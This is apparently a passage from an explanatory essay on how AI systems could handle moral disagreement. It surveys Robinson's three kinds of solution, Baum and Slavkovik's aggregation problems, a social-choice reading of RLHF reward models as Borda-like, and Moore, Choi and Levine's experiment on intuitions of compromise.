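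However, a thin aim doesn't show how reliable the voters are. Hospitals can check which doctors' patients recovered, but there is no such record for moral judgements, so Sally has no particular reason to think the process is more reliable than she is. Mulligan also allows for disputes with no right answer. A military commander might have to choose between protecting Chartres cathedral and saving some of his soldiers, and if the two goods have no common measure, there is no correct solution.

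The parties' beliefs about this affect which settlements they will accept. Someone who wanted Thai food can happily agree to have it next time, but someone who thinks abortion is murder won't think it fair to permit it in alternate years, even if the procedure gave her exactly her share of influence.

### Three ways for a machine to handle the dispute

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how these distinctions apply to an "AI Decider", an imaginary all-purpose system whose decisions affect people who disagree morally. When Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the system should weigh their opinions as evidence. When Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, it should look for a compromise. But Emma thinks that she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Both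 want to take the holiday, but only if it is permissible. Robinson finds three kinds of solution to moral disputes like this one in the literature on AI.

| Kind of solution | What the system does with people's views | What the solution assumes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Largely ignores them and applies a theory or set of principles | Designers can identify the true theory, or principles that people do or would accept | Consequentialism, human rights, rules that people would choose without knowing their own position in society |
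| Compromise | Feeds them into a procedure for finding a fair or acceptable outcome | Some such procedure is suitable, whether or not there are moral facts | Voting, pursuing several goals at once |
| Epistemic | Treats them as evidence of what is right | There are moral facts, and people's views are evidence about them | MEC, building one coherent view from many people's judgements |

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. Picking one theory is risky when the dispute is about which theory is true. Looking for common ground helps only where people already agree, and people who all accepted consequentialism would still disagree about which version to adopt. Asking what people would accept under ideal conditions starts new disputes. They might disagree about whether people who didn't know their own position would choose self-driving cars that give passengers no priority, and about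 why that hypothetical choice should bind anyone.

Robinson finds it unclear whether compromise solutions are more acceptable to people than epistemic ones, or whether epistemic solutions come closer to the truth. An epistemic method can give everybody's opinion equal weight, which may make its decisions as acceptable as those made by vote. Both kinds of solution also base the system's decisions on a range of human views, which should keep it from choosing very unpopular plans, such as filling the world with as many people as possible to maximise total well-being.

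Robinson also rejects two shortcuts. One is to prefer compromise because many people deny that there are moral facts, and a decision shouldn't presuppose what they dispute. But people also dispute which method to use, so this principle would rule out every decision. The other is to assume that there are moral facts because, if there are none, nothing matters and the assumption does no harm. She replies that what one does could still matter rationally.

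Moral uncertainty doesn't settle the choice either. A system might be unsure whether the law should require seatbelts but sure that a vote is the right way to decide. People might then disagree about whether to vote, and the system would need a way to handle that disagreement too. However many levels there are, its designers have to choose a method to start with. Robinson proposes starting with whichever method minimises *moral risk*, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong together with what would be lost. That method varies from case to case. A vote based on healthcare views inferred from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than an epistemic method that consults moral philosophers, but better information about the public could reverse this. She also warns that epistemic methods may be especially risky in ethics because people often disagree about what counts as moral evidence.

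Robinson suggests that supporters of all three kinds of solution might accept this standard, but it is less neutral than it looks. Designers who compare moral risks have to judge how likely each method is to go wrong and how bad that would be, which is very close to maximising expected choiceworthiness. They take on the role of the single judge in the adviser model and have the same difficulty comparing stakes. Someone who thinks that people are entitled to a vote whatever its results could accept the standard only if denying them a vote counts as a possible moral loss.

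### Moral and social aggregation

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate three operations that the formulas tend to blur:

- *Value aggregation* combines the considerations that bear on an option. All-species utilitarianism does this when it adds eradication's 9 points for people to its 6 points for animals.
- *Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across possible facts and moral theories. Baum and Slavkovik multiply each evaluation by the joint probability of the facts and the theory it rests on, and add up the products. This is MEC extended to factual doubt.
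- *Social aggregation*, which they also call choice aggregation, combines the preferences or judgements of different people.

They use *moral aggregation* to mean combining considerations within a system's own moral reasoning, as opposed to combining people's views. In their example, a moderation system must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it gets a plus for protecting children, a minus for suppressing history, and a neutral mark for the picture being in the public domain. Keeping it gets a minus and two pluses. If an option needs two pluses to be permissible, the system must keep the post. If a single minus rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The considerations are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the rule for combining them.

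A company that would rather not choose such a rule could ask its users. Baum and Slavkovik's main argument is that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, because somebody still has to decide who takes part, how to elicit and measure their views, and which procedure to use.

All of these choices arise in Abdullah's association. Hens have no vote, although the members disagree about whether hens count. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that someone might have to represent animals and small children, but whoever appoints a representative for the hens has already taken a position on whether they count. The result also depends on what the secretary asks. If he asks for each member's favourite proposal, leafleting gets 700 votes and cash transfers get 300. If he asks members to approve every proposal they rate at least halfway between their worst and their best, eradication gets all 1,000 votes,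 leafleting 700 and cash transfers 300.

Even with the voters and their rankings fixed, the rule can determine the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda rule, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A method called ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

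Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. If someone who thinks nudity is wrong wants her own phone to block nude pictures, other users' average opinion seems irrelevant. The economist Amartya Sen defended a condition of this kind, which gives each person the final say on certain matters, but he proved that no rule can always satisfy it along with other desirable conditions.

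The argument refutes the view that counting preferences is morally neutral, but a vote could still be better than a theory the designers picked. People who disagree bitterly about abortion often accept the same election rules, so moving a dispute from the issue to the procedure can make it easier to settle. Moral aggregation has a similar problem, since someone still has to choose between MEC and the Nash rule. Baum and Slavkovik want to keep social aggregation but make its assumptions explicit and open to challenge.

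### The case for social choice methods

Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a reply to Conitzer and colleagues, who want developers to use *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The two papers are closer than this suggests, because Conitzer and colleagues also treat the choice of participants, questions and voting rules as open problems. They argue that developers already combine people's views, often without examining how.

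In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to give responses scores that predict people's choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method assumes that people's choices reflect one true set of scores, apart from random error. When people really disagree, fitting the scores combines their preferences as a vote would, but by a rule that nobody designed.

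Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which vote it is. Reward models usually assume that the probability of people preferring response y to response z is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r is the score. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the best fit makes each response's average predicted rate of winning equal to its actual rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores rank responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. That is the ranking the Borda rule gives.

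The reward model is therefore sensitive to near-copies, as the Borda rule is. Suppose a chatbot has to recommend one of the three grants, and people who split 70 to 30, like the association's members, compare its draft answers. With one draft for each grant, leafleting scores highest. If the chatbot also produces two slightly worse drafts that recommend eradication, the original eradication draft beats a random rival 75% of the time and leafleting only 70%, so the reward model gives eradication the highest score. Abdullah needed two odd extra applications to get this result, but language models produce paraphrases all the time, so how often an answer appears among the drafts can affect which answer wins.

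Some developers replace each set of conflicting choices with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Leafleting then wins however many eradication drafts there are, but the method ignores the views of the 30%.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the vote explicit. A panel could rank the responses to each question, and a chosen voting rule could combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response, and the system could simulate a vote among a representative sample of them, even while answering a user. Robinson points out that it might be unfair to use systems that merely predict what a procedure would decide.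 That objection seems to apply here, because simulated voters can't change their minds or object to how the system describes them.

The same panel should also rate all the responses being compared. If a generous panel rated one response and a strict panel rated another, a response that everyone thought worse could score higher. Changing credences from room to room misled Szabo and Modgil's robot in a similar way.

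They also suggest a method that connects the two questions, in which the voters are ethical principles instead of people. Evaluators would explain their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately and to combine the ratings. It would then resemble a moral parliament in which the public had decided how the delegates' votes count.

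This would fill a gap in *constitutional AI*, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. The Anthropic researchers who introduced the method in 2022 said they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. Later work on collective constitutional AI drew on public input. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

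People who can't agree might also use different systems, as diners can split up and go to two restaurants. Conitzer and colleagues warn that a national government may need one system for everybody, that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues describe related proposals, such as training several reward models on different parts of the population and picking one at random for each answer, which amounts to the parliament's lottery. Tailoring a system to each user goes further, but it may reinforce what the user already thinks.

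Later work has mostly accepted that the choice of rule is a moral one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reads Conitzer and colleagues as saying that disagreement is irreducible, so developers need a principled way to combine views instead of looking for one true preference. This reading omits their expectation that a wider range of people will also give more accurate answers to questions of fact. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise total welfare within limits on the harm to any individual or group. A "social planner" sets those limits, which at least makes the moral choice explicit. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report which views a system's safety rules exclude, who set those rules, and whether the rules suppress some populations more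 than others. This is close to the openness that Baum and Slavkovik asked for.

### What people call the best compromise

If the choice of rule needs a justification, people's views about what makes a good compromise might provide one. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the option with the highest weighted sum of benefits or the one with the highest Nash product. Both formulas use group sizes in place of credences.

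Adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, were asked to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals, and participants had to choose the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit, shorten waits or journeys, or lengthen lives. In one scenario, a proposal would save the three groups $1, $101 and $101 a visit, and another would save each of them $51. The uneven proposal has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the even one has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201.

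In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, and Moore and colleagues used 18 of these in each of four health contexts. Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the sum appeared as an area, a three-dimensional chart in which the product appeared as a volume, or both. Each version had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to the scenarios in which the rules disagreed:

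| What participants saw | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| Numbers and the area chart | 76% | 12% |

In the other two versions, 67% and 73% chose the highest product. This preference was strong even with the area chart, which Moore and colleagues expected to favour the sum. The numbers alone seem to have confused people. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, only 42% of those without a chart chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

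It is less clear why people preferred the product. The word "compromise" may itself suggest an even division. Moore and colleagues checked whether participants were simply balancing the total against the gaps between groups, and the product explained their choices better wherever the two explanations made different predictions. But for two of the weights they tried giving those gaps, the predictions never differed, so the experiment can't rule out a simple dislike of inequality. It also used groups of equal size in the main scenarios, so it didn't test how people would treat a 70/30 division.

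The choice of rule matters more often in some sets of cases than in others. When Moore and colleagues drew benefits at random from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17% of the time. In data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars, they disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases. For Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas, the preprint reports disagreement in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, which is 1.5%, although its table gives 15%.

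Moore and colleagues also gave language models the scenarios, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did, but it did not reliably follow either rule. When both rules picked the same proposal in the main scenarios, GPT-4 chose that proposal more often than chance only if it had read a description of the product. With the randomly drawn benefits, it did better than chance in every version. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are several generations old, so the results are poor evidence of how current models would answer.

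The two rules disagree about Abdullah's association. If the outcome where nobody gets a grant counts as zero, the sum favours leafleting and the product favours eradication, so people who share the participants' intuitions might well call eradication the best compromise. It is less clear that Abdullah should draw the same conclusion about his private doubts. Moore and colleagues observe that the same formulas apply to one person who wants a burger but worries about animals, though the assumptions behind them may differ. In the experiment, the uneven proposal left a third of the people with almost nothing, and participants may have rejected it for those people's sake, a reason that doesn't apply to an outvoted theory.
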